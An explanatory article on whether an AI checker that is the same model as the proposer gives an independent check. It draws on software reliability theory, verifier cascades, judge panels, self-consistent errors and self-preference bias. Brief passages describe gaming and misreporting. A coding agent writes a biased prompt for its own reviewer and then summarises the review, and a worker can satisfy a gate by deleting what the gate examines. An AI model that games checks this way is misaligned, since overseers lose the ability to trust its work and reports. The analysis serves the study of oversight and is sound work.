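# When the checker is the same model as the proposer: procedural independence and shared failures

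## What it means for a checker to be independent of the proposer

Many AI systems use a large language model, a program that continues text, twice on the same job. One call, the proposer, produces an answer, a piece of code, a proof or an action, and another call, the checker, judges whether that output is right or safe. This resembles the engineering practice of having a colleague review a draft, except that the proposer and checker are often two runs of one model. Whether the second run counts as an independent check depends on the meaning of "independent", which system designers and statisticians use differently.

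Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read a project's files, run commands and change code while its user does something else. Suppose a user reports that a monthly sales summary leaves out the last day of the month. The agent finds the fault and writes a patch, which is a list of lines to change. A second call to the same model then receives the patch and has to decide whether it is correct.

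The model's output in each call depends on its weights and its context. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to any input, and they stay the same from one call to the next. The context is all the text available to the model in that call. In a coding session, according to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, this includes every message, every file the agent has read and the output of every command. The program uses the weights and context to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, draws one at random, adds it to the context and repeats the process. Because of this random drawing, called "sampling", the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

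Anthropic recommends having a subagent review a long task before the user counts it as done. The subagent is a separate run with its own context, and it receives the diff and the user's criteria but "not the reasoning that produced the change". Anthropic calls this an independent check. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, however, the general-purpose subagent runs on the parent conversation's model by default. The same default applies to subagents that developers define through Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Changing the reviewer's model takes one line, which the toolkit's example of a code reviewer includes. If no one adds that line, the model that wrote the patch also reviews it.

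A checker that is the same model as the proposer is a *same-model sub-oracle* if the rest of the procedure takes its verdict as given. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides that a program's behaviour is correct, and "sub-" means that this one is part of a larger procedure. For example, a reviewer with the same weights as the coding agent is a sub-oracle if the agent merges the patch as soon as the reviewer reports no faults. The reviewer is only an adviser if a programmer reads its findings, runs the code and then decides, so its mistakes need not become the system's mistakes.

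### Procedural independence

A checker has procedural independence when it runs separately and the proposer can influence it only through the output under review. It needs its own call, its own prompt and a sealed context, meaning a fresh context that holds only what the checker needs and none of the proposer's conversation or reasoning. The seal matters because a checker that sees the proposer's conversation receives an argument for the patch along with the patch. Course slides from UT Austin call agreement in that situation "the easy continuation", but also caution that a fresh context is "not automatically smarter".

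Anyone who can read the configuration can establish procedural independence, but the details matter. A subagent in Anthropic's toolkit starts without the parent's conversation, but its context includes its own instructions, its tool definitions and usually the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. If that file is wrong about how the company closes its accounts, both the proposer and the checker receive the mistake.

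A parent agent can pass information to a subagent only through a prompt, and when the coding agent is the one delegating the review, it writes that prompt. It may write that it has fixed the month-end fault and wants confirmation. The reviewer then starts from the proposer's opinion of its own work, so its context is no longer sealed. Having a person or a fixed script write the prompt prevents this. Repeated reviews can have a similar problem, because a developer can resume an earlier subagent, which keeps its full history and starts the second round with its first verdict in view. The parent receives the reviewer's final message word for word but may summarise it for the user, in which case a user who reads only the summary gets the proposer's account of the review.

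Some designers enforce the separation rather than rely on good habits. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness (the software that runs an agent in a loop) in which a worker attempts a task and a gate decides whether the task is done. The worker cannot write to the gate. The paper proves that no step is marked "done" without a gate verdict in an append-only log, and that the worker's own claim to have finished does not affect the decision.

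They also acknowledge the proof's limits. By independence they mean structural independence, "not statistical", and the proof does not show that the worker's and gate's errors are uncorrelated. The log records a verdict for every step but does not show that the verdict was correct. When they tested their own catalogue, they found 47 gates that a worker could satisfy by deleting what the gate was meant to examine. All of that code had shipped and passed review.

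### What can differ when the weights are the same

A model's output depends on its weights, its context and the random draws made during sampling. A proposer and a checker with the same weights can therefore differ only in their context and their random draws. Giving them different tools is a way of giving them different context, because a test run or a database query affects the checker's verdict by adding its result to the checker's context.

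These differences can matter a lot. In the example, the proposer received a complaint about missing sales, while the checker received a short patch and was asked whether it was correct. Spotting a fault in ten lines of finished code is a different task from avoiding it while writing them, and the same model may be good at the first but bad at the second. Two calls that share weights will therefore not necessarily fail together.

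They do make it a live possibility. Suppose that training has left the model with a wrong fact about a date library, so that it treats the end of a date range as included when the library excludes it. The proposer relies on this and writes a patch that still drops the last day. A sealed context removes the proposer's explanation, but the wrong fact was never in the explanation. It comes with the weights, and the checker has the same weights. Drawing several verdicts helps only if the error is erratic. If the model gets the library wrong every time, ten samples agree with each other and all ten accept the patch. A test run that prints the totals for 31 January is another matter, since it puts something into the context that the weights did not supply. (A later section goes through the kinds of failure that identical weights can share.)

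Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, describe a related way for a program and its tests to share an error. An agent interprets a specification and derives both the code and the tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the code and tests agree with each other but not with the specification. Having another agent write the tests reduces the problem only if that agent does not inherit the interpretation, and it can inherit it by reading the code. This is a difficulty for procedural independence, which lets the checker see the output, because a patch's variable names and comments reflect how its author understood the problem. Sion and April propose that the verifier write its first checks from the specification before it sees the program. They argue that using the same underlying model may still preserve part of the correlation between errors, and they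 treat the size of that part as an empirical question.

### Failure independence

In the statistical sense, a checker has failure independence from a proposer if it is no more likely to fail on a case because the proposer got it wrong. A checker can let an error through only where there is one, so the relevant measure is its miss rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts. Failure independence requires the checker to have the same miss rate on the proposer's errors as on comparable errors from other sources.

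Suppose a team tests a checker by planting errors in good code, and the checker misses 10% of them. The proposer then produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The team expects 10 wrong outputs to get through, and promises its users as much. But the checker misses 40% of this proposer's errors, so 40 get through. If it also accepts all 900 correct outputs, about 4.3% of what it accepts is wrong, compared with the 1.1% the team expected. The check still helps, because without it 10% would be wrong.

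*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) divides the checker's miss rate on the proposer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws seeded independently of the proposer. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio above 1 indicates correlated failure. A ratio below 1 means the checker catches this proposer's flaws more reliably than the seeded ones, which can happen if the checker and proposer have complementary strengths. In the example the ratio is 4. The next section derives the ratio from the probability that both calls fail.

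Planted errors are often cruder than natural ones. A checker might miss 40% of the proposer's errors merely because they are subtle, in which case an unrelated model would miss them at a similar rate and the shared weights would explain little. A ratio of 4 is bad for users either way, but it is evidence about the effect of shared weights only if the two sets of errors are comparable, meaning about equally hard to find.

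The ratio measures how well a test on other people's errors can forecast a checker's performance on this proposer's errors, not how accurate the checker is. A checker that accepts everything misses 100% of both kinds of error, so its ratio is exactly 1, which makes it perfectly independent even though it is useless. A checker that misses 1% of planted errors and 4% of the proposer's own has the same ratio as the one in the example but is ten times better.

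Ghanem concludes that independence is a property of a checker and a proposer as a pair, not of the checker alone. The same checker may be independent of one proposer and correlated with another. A human reviewer also loses some independence by reading the machine's verdict before forming a view, even if the organisation chart shows the reviewer as independent.

Procedural independence is part of the system's design, so a reader can confirm it from the settings before the system runs. Failure independence depends on how much the proposer's and checker's errors overlap on a certain kind of work, which somebody has to measure by counting errors. (The section on disclosure explains how to do this for a given pair.) The overlap can change when a provider updates the model, even if the configuration file stays the same, so Ghanem wants a new measurement after every update.

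### The three independences of IEEE 1012

Engineers of safety-critical software dealt with a version of this problem long before language models. IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronic engineers, has published Standard 1012 on verification and validation since 1986. Verification checks whether a product meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. The current edition appeared in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025). An annex to the 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) defines independent verification and validation by three parameters.

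*Technical independence* requires people who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem. The annex describes a "fresh viewpoint" that catches subtle errors overlooked by those too close to the solution. *Managerial independence* places the work in a separate organisation, which chooses what to test and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. *Financial independence* puts the budget outside the developers' control, so that nobody can block an inconvenient inquiry by withholding money. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of the Space Shuttle's software, uses the same three dimensions.

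The 2004 annex covers tools as well as personnel. Verifiers should have their own test and analysis tools, and where they share a tool with the developers, such as a compiler or simulator, they should run qualification tests to check that it does not mask errors in the software. The annex also grades weaker arrangements. When a company verifies its own product with other staff, the verifiers may overlook errors because they use the same assumptions or development environment that hid those errors from the developers.

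Sion and April adapt the three parameters to agents. Technical independence means that the verifier does not share the builder's conversation, rationale or artifacts, and may also run on a different model. Managerial independence means that the builder's control loop does not start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace the financial parameter with incentives, meaning that nobody should reward a verifier for a passing result. By these criteria, a reviewer that the coding agent launches for itself has a fresh viewpoint but little managerial independence, whether or not the two share weights.

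Ghanem goes further, arguing that the criteria in IEEE 1012 are proxies for a statistical property and no longer indicate it when the proposer and checker share a model. Suppose a bank hires one firm to write its payment software and another to verify it. The firms have separate staff, management and budgets, so on paper they satisfy all three criteria, but both license the same language model, one to write the code and the other to review it. If the model has a blind spot for some kind of flaw, both firms have it. Ghanem extends the argument to firms that fine-tune from the same base model or train on the same public text, with identical weights as the extreme case. He concludes that assessors must measure independence on the specific pair of proposer and checker.

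One reply from within the standard is that a language model used by both firms is a shared tool, and the 2004 annex calls for verifiers to qualify shared tools. On a strict reading, two firms that never tested their common model for masked errors have not achieved full technical independence. However, the annex exempts off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use, and a firm could try to claim that exemption for a popular model. The rule is also written for tools like compilers, which translate what programmers write without judging it. A model that drafts the code and reviews it does work that the annex assigns to personnel. The test for personnel is whether they took part in the development, and it can't be sensibly applied to two calls to the same weights.

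Ghanem holds that the proxies, which were designed for people, are still useful when the reviewer is a person. He hypothesizes that systems that build, defend and test software fail together across all three roles when they come from one source, but he notes that nobody has yet measured this directly.

### Four design choices that go under the name of independence

Descriptions of AI review often use "independent" for several different design choices. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) proposes separate terms for them. The table applies these terms to a reviewer subagent that a coding agent launches on default settings.

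| Dimension | Song's definition | The default reviewer of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Context independence | The reviewer has no access to the conversation that produced the work | Yes, provided the prompt repeats none of it |
| Temporal independence | The review is a single pass, with no memory of earlier rounds | Yes on a first run, no if someone resumes the subagent |
| Structural independence | The reviewer is not subordinate to the generator | Doubtful, since the coding agent starts the review and receives its findings |
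| Model independence | The reviewer is a different model, typically from another developer | No |

Song adds a modifier, information restriction, for a reviewer that receives the work without the original request. This goes further than a sealed context, which may include the requirements if the checker needs them. In the example, a reviewer that sees only the patch can judge whether the code is sound, but it cannot tell that the user wanted the last day of the month included.

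This vocabulary lets a team say exactly what it has separated. An outsider can check a claim such as "The reviewer had context independence but not model independence" against the settings. But such claims, including claims of model independence, describe only the design. Song warns in the definition that a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors.

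## What probability theory says about checks that share errors

Song's terms describe how a team has set up a review but do not give an error rate, which people often estimate by multiplying. If the proposer is wrong 10% of the time and a checker misses 20% of errors, then 2% of outputs are wrong and accepted, and a second check of the same quality should reduce that to 0.4%. This assumes that each check misses the same share of the errors that reach it. Software engineers examined that assumption in the 1980s, and their mathematics applies to language models with few changes.

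### Two attempts at the same case

Designers of critical systems such as flight controls were then considering *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating, and the computer takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Hardware parts tend to wear out at different times, so a spare usually works when the first part fails. Designers hoped that separately written programs would fail at different times too. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why they generally would not, even if the teams never communicated.

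Let x stand for one case that the program may have to handle, and let θ(x) be the chance that a version fails on x when someone picks it at random from all the versions that programmers might have written. Hard cases have a high θ and easy ones a low θ. For a fixed case, two versions picked independently both fail with probability θ(x)². Users do not send the same case every time, however, so the probability that both versions fail on a random case is the average of θ² over the cases:

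P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E stands for an average that weights each case by how often it comes up, and Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much the cases differ in difficulty. The second equality rearranges the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the answer that multiplication gives, and Var(θ) is the excess over that answer. The excess is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

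Suppose that 80% of cases are easy, with a failure probability θ of 0.05, and 20% are hard, with θ = 0.30. A single version fails 10% of the time. Multiplying their failure rates gives a 1% chance that two versions fail together, but the actual chance is the average of θ², which is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 2%. Once the first version has failed, the second fails with probability 20% rather than 10%. Neither version influences the other, but the first failure is evidence that the case is hard.

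Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe this as the difference between conditional and unconditional independence. The two versions are conditionally independent because, once the case is known, one version's failure gives no further information about the other. They are not unconditionally independent, because users do not know in advance which cases are hard. This is close to the distinction between procedural independence and failure independence. Keeping the teams apart can at best make the versions conditionally independent, but the promised low joint failure rate depends on unconditional independence.

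When failures are rare, multiplying failure rates can greatly underestimate how often two programs fail together. Littlewood and colleagues construct an example with four possible programs and five possible inputs, in which a random program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying the failure rates gives a 0.0034% chance that two random programs fail together, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. All four programs handle the most common input correctly, and nearly all the failures fall on two rare inputs.

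Eckhardt and Lee make the same point about low error rates. In one example, a single version fails twice in 10,000 runs, and a designer wants a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but their model requires 17. They invented the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one, so the example illustrates a possibility and may not be typical. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, described in the next section, confirmed that separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

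### Why repeated samples fit this case

Treating two human teams' programs as random picks from a population of possible versions is an idealisation, because that population is imaginary. The assumption is close to literally true for a language model, since anyone can call the model a thousand times with the same prompt, and the random draws in one call do not affect those in another. θ(x) is then the share of samples that fail on case x, and two samples are independent once the case is fixed. Eckhardt and Lee's equation therefore applies to two answers, or two verdicts, that one model gives to the same prompt.

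The equation also shows why it matters how much θ varies across cases. A model may get most cases right almost every time and a few wrong almost every time. At the extreme, θ is either 0 or 1 for each case, so E[θ²] equals E[θ] and the second sample fails whenever the first does. The model with a wrong fact about its date library fails this way on every patch that depends on that fact. If θ is 1 for 10% of cases and 0 for the rest, two samples both fail 10% of the time, and twenty samples all fail just as often.

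A single θ does not quite fit a proposer and a checker with the same weights, because writing a patch and judging one are different jobs and may have different values of θ.

### Unlike attempts

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods, for instance in different programming languages. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the probability that both fail is

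P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If A and B are the same method, the covariance becomes the variance and the equation reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when A's hard cases tend to be easy for B. The two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

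The ratio that Ghanem uses to measure correlated failure follows from this equation. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that the proposer gets case x wrong, and θ_B(x) the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer to x. The checker's miss rate on the proposer's own errors is E[θ_A θ_B] divided by E[θ_A]. If someone plants errors without regard to which cases the proposer finds hard, the miss rate on those is E[θ_B]. Dividing the first miss rate by the second gives

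ratio = 1 + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) / (E[θ_A] E[θ_B])

In the earlier example, where the ratio was 4, both calls fail on 4% of cases, compared with the 1% that independence predicts.

A positive covariance, like a high ratio, does not show that shared weights are the cause, since Eckhardt and Lee's separate teams also have one. Measuring the effect of shared weights would require running an unrelated checker of similar overall quality on the same proposer's errors and seeing how much lower its miss rate is.

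*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies both results to checks instead of programs. Repeating one kind of check always leaves at least as many faults as independence predicts, and exactly as many only if every fault is equally hard to find. Combining two different kinds can leave more or fewer faults than predicted, depending on the covariance.

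Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on railway signalling. Psychologists trained students either to read code or to run tests, and each student then looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. The results of 27 code readers and 36 testers gave a miss rate for every fault under each method. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated the share of faults that two rounds of checking would leave undetected.

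| Two rounds of checking | Faults left in program 1 | Faults left in program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One round of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One round of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The covariance was negative for program 2 and slightly positive for program 1, but one round of each method beat two rounds of either in both programs. The type of fault explains much of the pattern. Code readers missed 70% of the faults involving one way of labelling train routes, while testers missed 29%. Of the remaining faults, readers missed 33% and testers missed 55%. The evidence is thin because there were only 16 faults and the researchers calculated the combined figures by multiplying miss rates rather than having anyone apply both methods.

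Mixing can help even without a negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues prove that if two rounds of A and two rounds of B are equally good, one round of each is better than two rounds of either, unless A and B have the same difficulty function. This supports replacing a second check by the same model with one by a different, equally good model. If the other model is much weaker, the theorem does not apply, and the mixture can be worse than running the stronger check twice.

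### A chain of checks and its floor

Designers sometimes put several checks in a row and release an output only if all of them accept it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes such chains when the checks share errors. Each wrong output has its own probability α of being accepted by one check. This α plays the same role as θ did for faults, but it applies to a particular wrong output of this proposer. If the checks are repeated runs of one checker, the probability that all k runs accept that output is α^k. The share of wrong outputs that passes all k checks is the average of α^k over the proposer's errors.

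In the earlier example, the proposer is wrong 10% of the time and the check misses 20% of those errors. That 20% is an average, and very different sets of errors can have the same average. In the first set, every error has α = 0.2. In the second, 15% of errors have α = 1, so the checker never catches them, and the rest have α of about 0.06. The table gives the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted.

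| Number of checks | Every error has α = 0.2 | 15% of errors have α = 1, the rest about 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.53% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 1.50% |
| 10 | 0.000001% | 1.50% |

A team that ran only one check could not tell these situations apart. After three checks, the second situation leaves about 19 times as many errors as the first, and further checks remove almost none of them. The error rate in the second situation cannot fall below 1.5% of all outputs, because the proposer gets 10% of outputs wrong and the checker never catches 15% of those errors.

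Han attributes this to a survivorship effect. Of the errors that pass the first check in the second situation, three quarters are of the kind that always passes. The second check therefore gets a much harder set of errors than the first and misses 76% of them, even though the checker is the same. A weak check of a different kind would catch more of these errors. Suppose that a test suite misses half of all errors, whatever their α. Run after one model check, it would reduce the wrong and accepted outputs from 2% to 1%, while a second model check would reduce them only to 1.53%.

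The floor exists only if some errors have α exactly equal to 1. If α is spread smoothly between 0 and 1, more checks keep helping, but far more slowly than multiplying the miss rates would suggest. In one of Han's examples, half of the proposer's outputs are wrong, one check misses 30% of the errors, and two verdicts on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. After ten checks, 0.0006% of accepted outputs would be wrong if the checks were independent. The correct share is 1.8%, about 3,000 times as high.

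The analysis so far assumes that every correct output passes every check, but real checkers reject some correct outputs. Han therefore gives each correct output its own chance of acceptance too, and a long chain of checks can then make the accepted outputs less accurate. In the example, one check accepts on average 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If half of the outputs are correct at the start, five checks raise the accuracy of the accepted ones to 78.7%, but twenty checks lower it to 62.3%. Only outputs that pass almost every time survive a long chain, and in this example those outputs are wrong more often than the ones that survive five checks.

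Two verdicts on each of many wrong outputs are enough to estimate the correlation between verdicts. Estimating the floor takes more verdicts per error. In Han's simulations, five were barely enough to distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but 50 were enough. The distinction hardly matters for a chain of three checks, because an error with α = 0.97 still gets through all three 91% of the time.

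Han tested these methods only on data generated from the theory itself and left measurement on real proposers and checkers to later work. The arithmetic is sound, but it does not establish what share of a given model's errors have α near 1.

### How many judges a panel is worth

Some systems ask a panel of models to vote instead of requiring every check to accept. A common summary of the overlap in such a panel is its effective size. Suppose that n judges each have errors with the same variance, and that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for n independent judges. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is

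n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use this formula with ρ averaged over all pairs of judges. They made ten judges by giving each of five open-weight models two styles of prompt. Each judge picked the better response in 1,133 pairs of responses, and the researchers compared its choices with reference labels. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The formula has an upper limit of 1/ρ, so at this correlation the judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones, however many are added.

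Ignoring the overlap can change the result of an evaluation. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges significantly favoured the responses that the benchmark marks as better. In one category, the result was significant in 79% of the sets when they counted every vote as a separate observation, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

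Effective size measures how much the judges' errors coincide, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. On 400 of the pairs, a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56 and an effective size of only 1.41, but its majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Five of the open judges had a higher effective size, 2.77, but were right 70.5% of the time. The three strong judges made few errors, though the errors they did make tended to coincide.

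In the ten-judge panel, two judges from the same model family were the same model with different prompts, so the panel can also be used to examine the effect of shared weights. Hossain and colleagues predicted that these pairs would share more errors than pairs of different models. Their correlation was 0.19 higher on one dataset, as predicted, but 0.08 lower on the other. Using one model with two prompts therefore does not always produce more overlap than using two different models. The judges were comparing responses written by others, so the result does not show what happens when a model judges its own errors.

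A single correlation can also hide how errors are distributed. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in a small group of judges, the average correlation can fall while majority decisions get worse. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee similarly doubted that one coefficient could summarize the chance of joint failure, which varies from input to input.

### Whether a fresh context adds information

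The data processing inequality states that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. If a script builds the checker's context by copying the request and the patch from the proposer's session, that context therefore cannot carry more information about whether the patch is correct than the whole session did. The random draws made during sampling vary the checker's output but add no evidence. A sceptic might conclude that a sealed context cannot help at all.

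*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) reviews two results of this kind. Tran and Kiela use the inequality to argue that one agent uses information better than several agents that pass each other summaries, given equal amounts of reasoning. Ao and colleagues prove that, without new outside signals, no network of agents can outperform a single ideal decision maker who has all the network's information.

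The sceptic is right that a fresh context by itself adds no evidence, so any benefit must come from using the same evidence differently. But the inequality limits only what an ideal reasoner could extract from that evidence. Tran and Kiela's result assumes "perfect context utilization", meaning that an agent gets as much out of a long context as out of a short one. An ideal reasoner would lose nothing by seeing the proposer's 40 files and mistaken explanation, because it could give them the right weight. A language model may weigh them badly, and if it does, removing them could lower its miss rate without adding any evidence.

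Anchan and Sen build this limitation into a simplified model. A task is a chain of steps, and the chance of failing at a step rises with the amount of text in the context. Handing the work to a fresh agent resets the context but loses something in the handover. A handover helps when resetting the context raises the chance of success more than the handover loss lowers it. They tested this on a ledger reconciliation task with one language model. From separate measurements of the two effects, they predicted that splitting the task would succeed more often than using a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps. It did, and the success rates were within 9 percentage points of the predictions.

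That evidence is about dividing up work, not checking it. For checkers, Anchan and Sen define an effective catch rate as the checker's ordinary catch rate multiplied by one minus its dependence on the proposer. A checker that would ordinarily catch 80% of errors, but has a dependence of 0.5, would catch 40%. They say their proposition about verifiers rests on an untested hypothesis. The theory therefore leaves open whether a fresh context makes the same model a better checker, which is a question for the experiments in a later section.

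In Han's terms, a fresh context can lower α for errors that got through because of something in the old context, but there is no obvious way for it to lower α for errors that come from the weights.

### Why a dependent checker can still be worth running

A dependent checker can still be useful. Eckhardt and Lee's five versions were far from independent, but a majority vote among them still failed about 100 times less often than a single version. In the table above, the first check removes four fifths of the errors whether or not there is a floor. Han concludes that correlation doesn't reduce the benefit of the first check, but does make it less safe to extrapolate from that check to later ones. This holds only if the team measured the first check's miss rate on the proposer's own errors, not on planted ones.

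A single check improves the accuracy of accepted outputs whenever it accepts a larger share of correct outputs than of wrong ones. If the proposer is wrong 10% of the time, and a heavily dependent checker accepts 80% of its errors and 90% of its correct outputs, the share of errors among accepted outputs falls from 10% to 9.0%. The verifier gain (the rise in accuracy due to the checker) is therefore one percentage point. The checker also rejects nine correct outputs for every two wrong ones, which may be acceptable if a rejection only triggers another attempt that takes little compute, but not if a programmer has to investigate each one. If the checker accepted only 70% of correct outputs, it would raise the share of errors to 11.3%.

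### What the calculations assume

Eckhardt and Lee, Littlewood and Miller, and Han all assume that the attempts are independent once the case or the wrong output is fixed. Procedural independence makes this assumption plausible. If the checker reads the proposer's reasoning, or a second checker reads the first one's verdict, one failure can directly cause another, and the formulas no longer hold. Even a checker with a sealed context sees the proposer's output. If a case has one wrong answer that looks convincing and another that is obviously absurd, the checker's chance of failing depends on which one the proposer gave. Han avoids this problem by attaching α to the wrong output instead of the case.

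The averages also depend on the mix of cases. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs keep coming from the same distribution, so a team's miss rate on web applications may not hold for accounting software. Their formula averages over many random pairs of versions, and a particular pair may do better or worse. Two specific programs can even fail on entirely different inputs and so never fail together.

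Han's basic model treats all the checks in a chain as interchangeable. This suits repeated calls to one checker, but a chain that mixes a model, a test suite and a person would need a separate α for each kind of check on each wrong output. The effective number of judges supports the weakest conclusion of these calculations because it describes only the variance of an average. It does not give the probability that all the judges accept the same wrong output, which is the relevant probability when a system releases whatever its checkers unanimously approve.

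## Which failures two copies of a model can share

Han's floor and Ghanem's ratio describe how often a proposer and a checker fail together, but not why. A design change helps only if it removes the cause. A failure can reach both calls through the weights, the inputs they both receive, or the proposer's context. These three categories are a working classification, not an established taxonomy. The table applies them to the patch that still drops the last day of the month.

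| What carries the failure | How it could arise in the example | Could a sealed context remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (a false belief) | Training left the model with a wrong fact about the date library | No |
| Weights (a taste) | The patch follows the model's own coding habits, so it looks sound to a checker with the same habits | No, even if the checker does not know who wrote the patch |
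| Common inputs | The accounting rules say that the month closes "at midnight on the 31st", and both calls take this to mean the midnight that begins the 31st | Only if the checker can do without the faulty input |
| The proposer's context | The proposer wrote earlier in the session that it had confirmed the date range, and the checker reads this | Yes |

A shared failure can have several causes at once, because the weights affect how a model reads every document and conversation. The practical test is therefore what a designer would have to change to stop the checker from repeating the mistake.

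### False beliefs in the weights

A model that has learned something false may repeat it however often someone asks. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. To identify one, they first take the model's greedy answer, which it produces by always picking the most probable next piece of text. They then draw 15 more answers to the same question with moderate randomness. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples mean the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each implies the other.

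The definition includes some errors that the model doesn't make every time. A wrong answer that a model gives 90% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of appearing in all 15 samples. Self-consistent errors are close to the extreme case in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where every attempt fails, but for some of them, enough additional samples would produce a different answer.

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error on science questions (the SciQ dataset) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). They used nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of their errors. All nine models date from 2024, and none is large by current standards, so the trend may not hold for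 newer systems.

The researchers also tested how well four methods detect each kind of error. To compare them fairly, they built two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers, all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. They scored the methods by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions.

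| Method | Evidence it uses | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | The average probability that the model gave to the pieces of its answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | The probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | How much ten sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.88 | 0.46 |
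| Probe | The model's internal states, read by a small trained classifier | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy is the best at detecting inconsistent errors, but it does slightly worse than chance on self-consistent ones. This follows almost directly from its definition, since it treats disagreement among samples as a warning sign and the researchers selected these errors because the samples agree. Correct answers were not selected this way, so some of them vary more than the errors and look more suspicious.

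The fall in P(True) is more informative because the method does not compare samples. It is also close to the simplest possible same-model checker, since its prompt contains only the question and the proposed answer. Across four models and two datasets, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.85 on inconsistent errors but between 0.53 and 0.75 on self-consistent ones. A model thus has the most trouble recognising the errors it makes most reliably. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, this is evidence of a positive covariance between the proposer's difficulty and the checker's. These AUROC figures do not give a miss rate, which would depend on the threshold at which the checker rejects an answer.

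The P(True) check already ran in a sealed context, so sealing the context could not remove these failures. The checker still did better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.63. Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from misconceptions common in the training data or from biases that supervised training introduces, but they tested neither explanation. They also found that different models seldom share these errors (discussed in a later section).

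### A taste for familiar text

Copies of a model with the same weights can share preferences as well as beliefs. One such preference is self-preference, a model's tendency, when acting as a judge, to favour its own text over text of equal quality from other sources. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports early experiments in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judged pairs of news summaries without being told who wrote them. One summary in each pair was the judge's own, and the other came from a different model or a person. All three judges favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could pick out its own with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own text, and self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with recognition. They caution that this correlation does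 not prove that judges favour a text because they recognise it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation for self-preference that does not require a model to recognise its own output. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A text has low perplexity, and is loosely speaking familiar, if the model gives each successive piece a high probability. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by choosing pieces to which it gave high probability. A judge that favours familiar text will therefore tend to favour its own output.

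To test this, Wataoka and colleagues used conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two responses. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other response, GPT-4 still chose its own 57.5% of the time. GPT-4 had the largest bias, but its perplexity values were not available, so the researchers could test their explanation only on six open models. Four of these favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and they treated their own responses much like others with the same perplexity. Newer Llama models, added to cover more capable systems, also favoured low-perplexity text more than people did.

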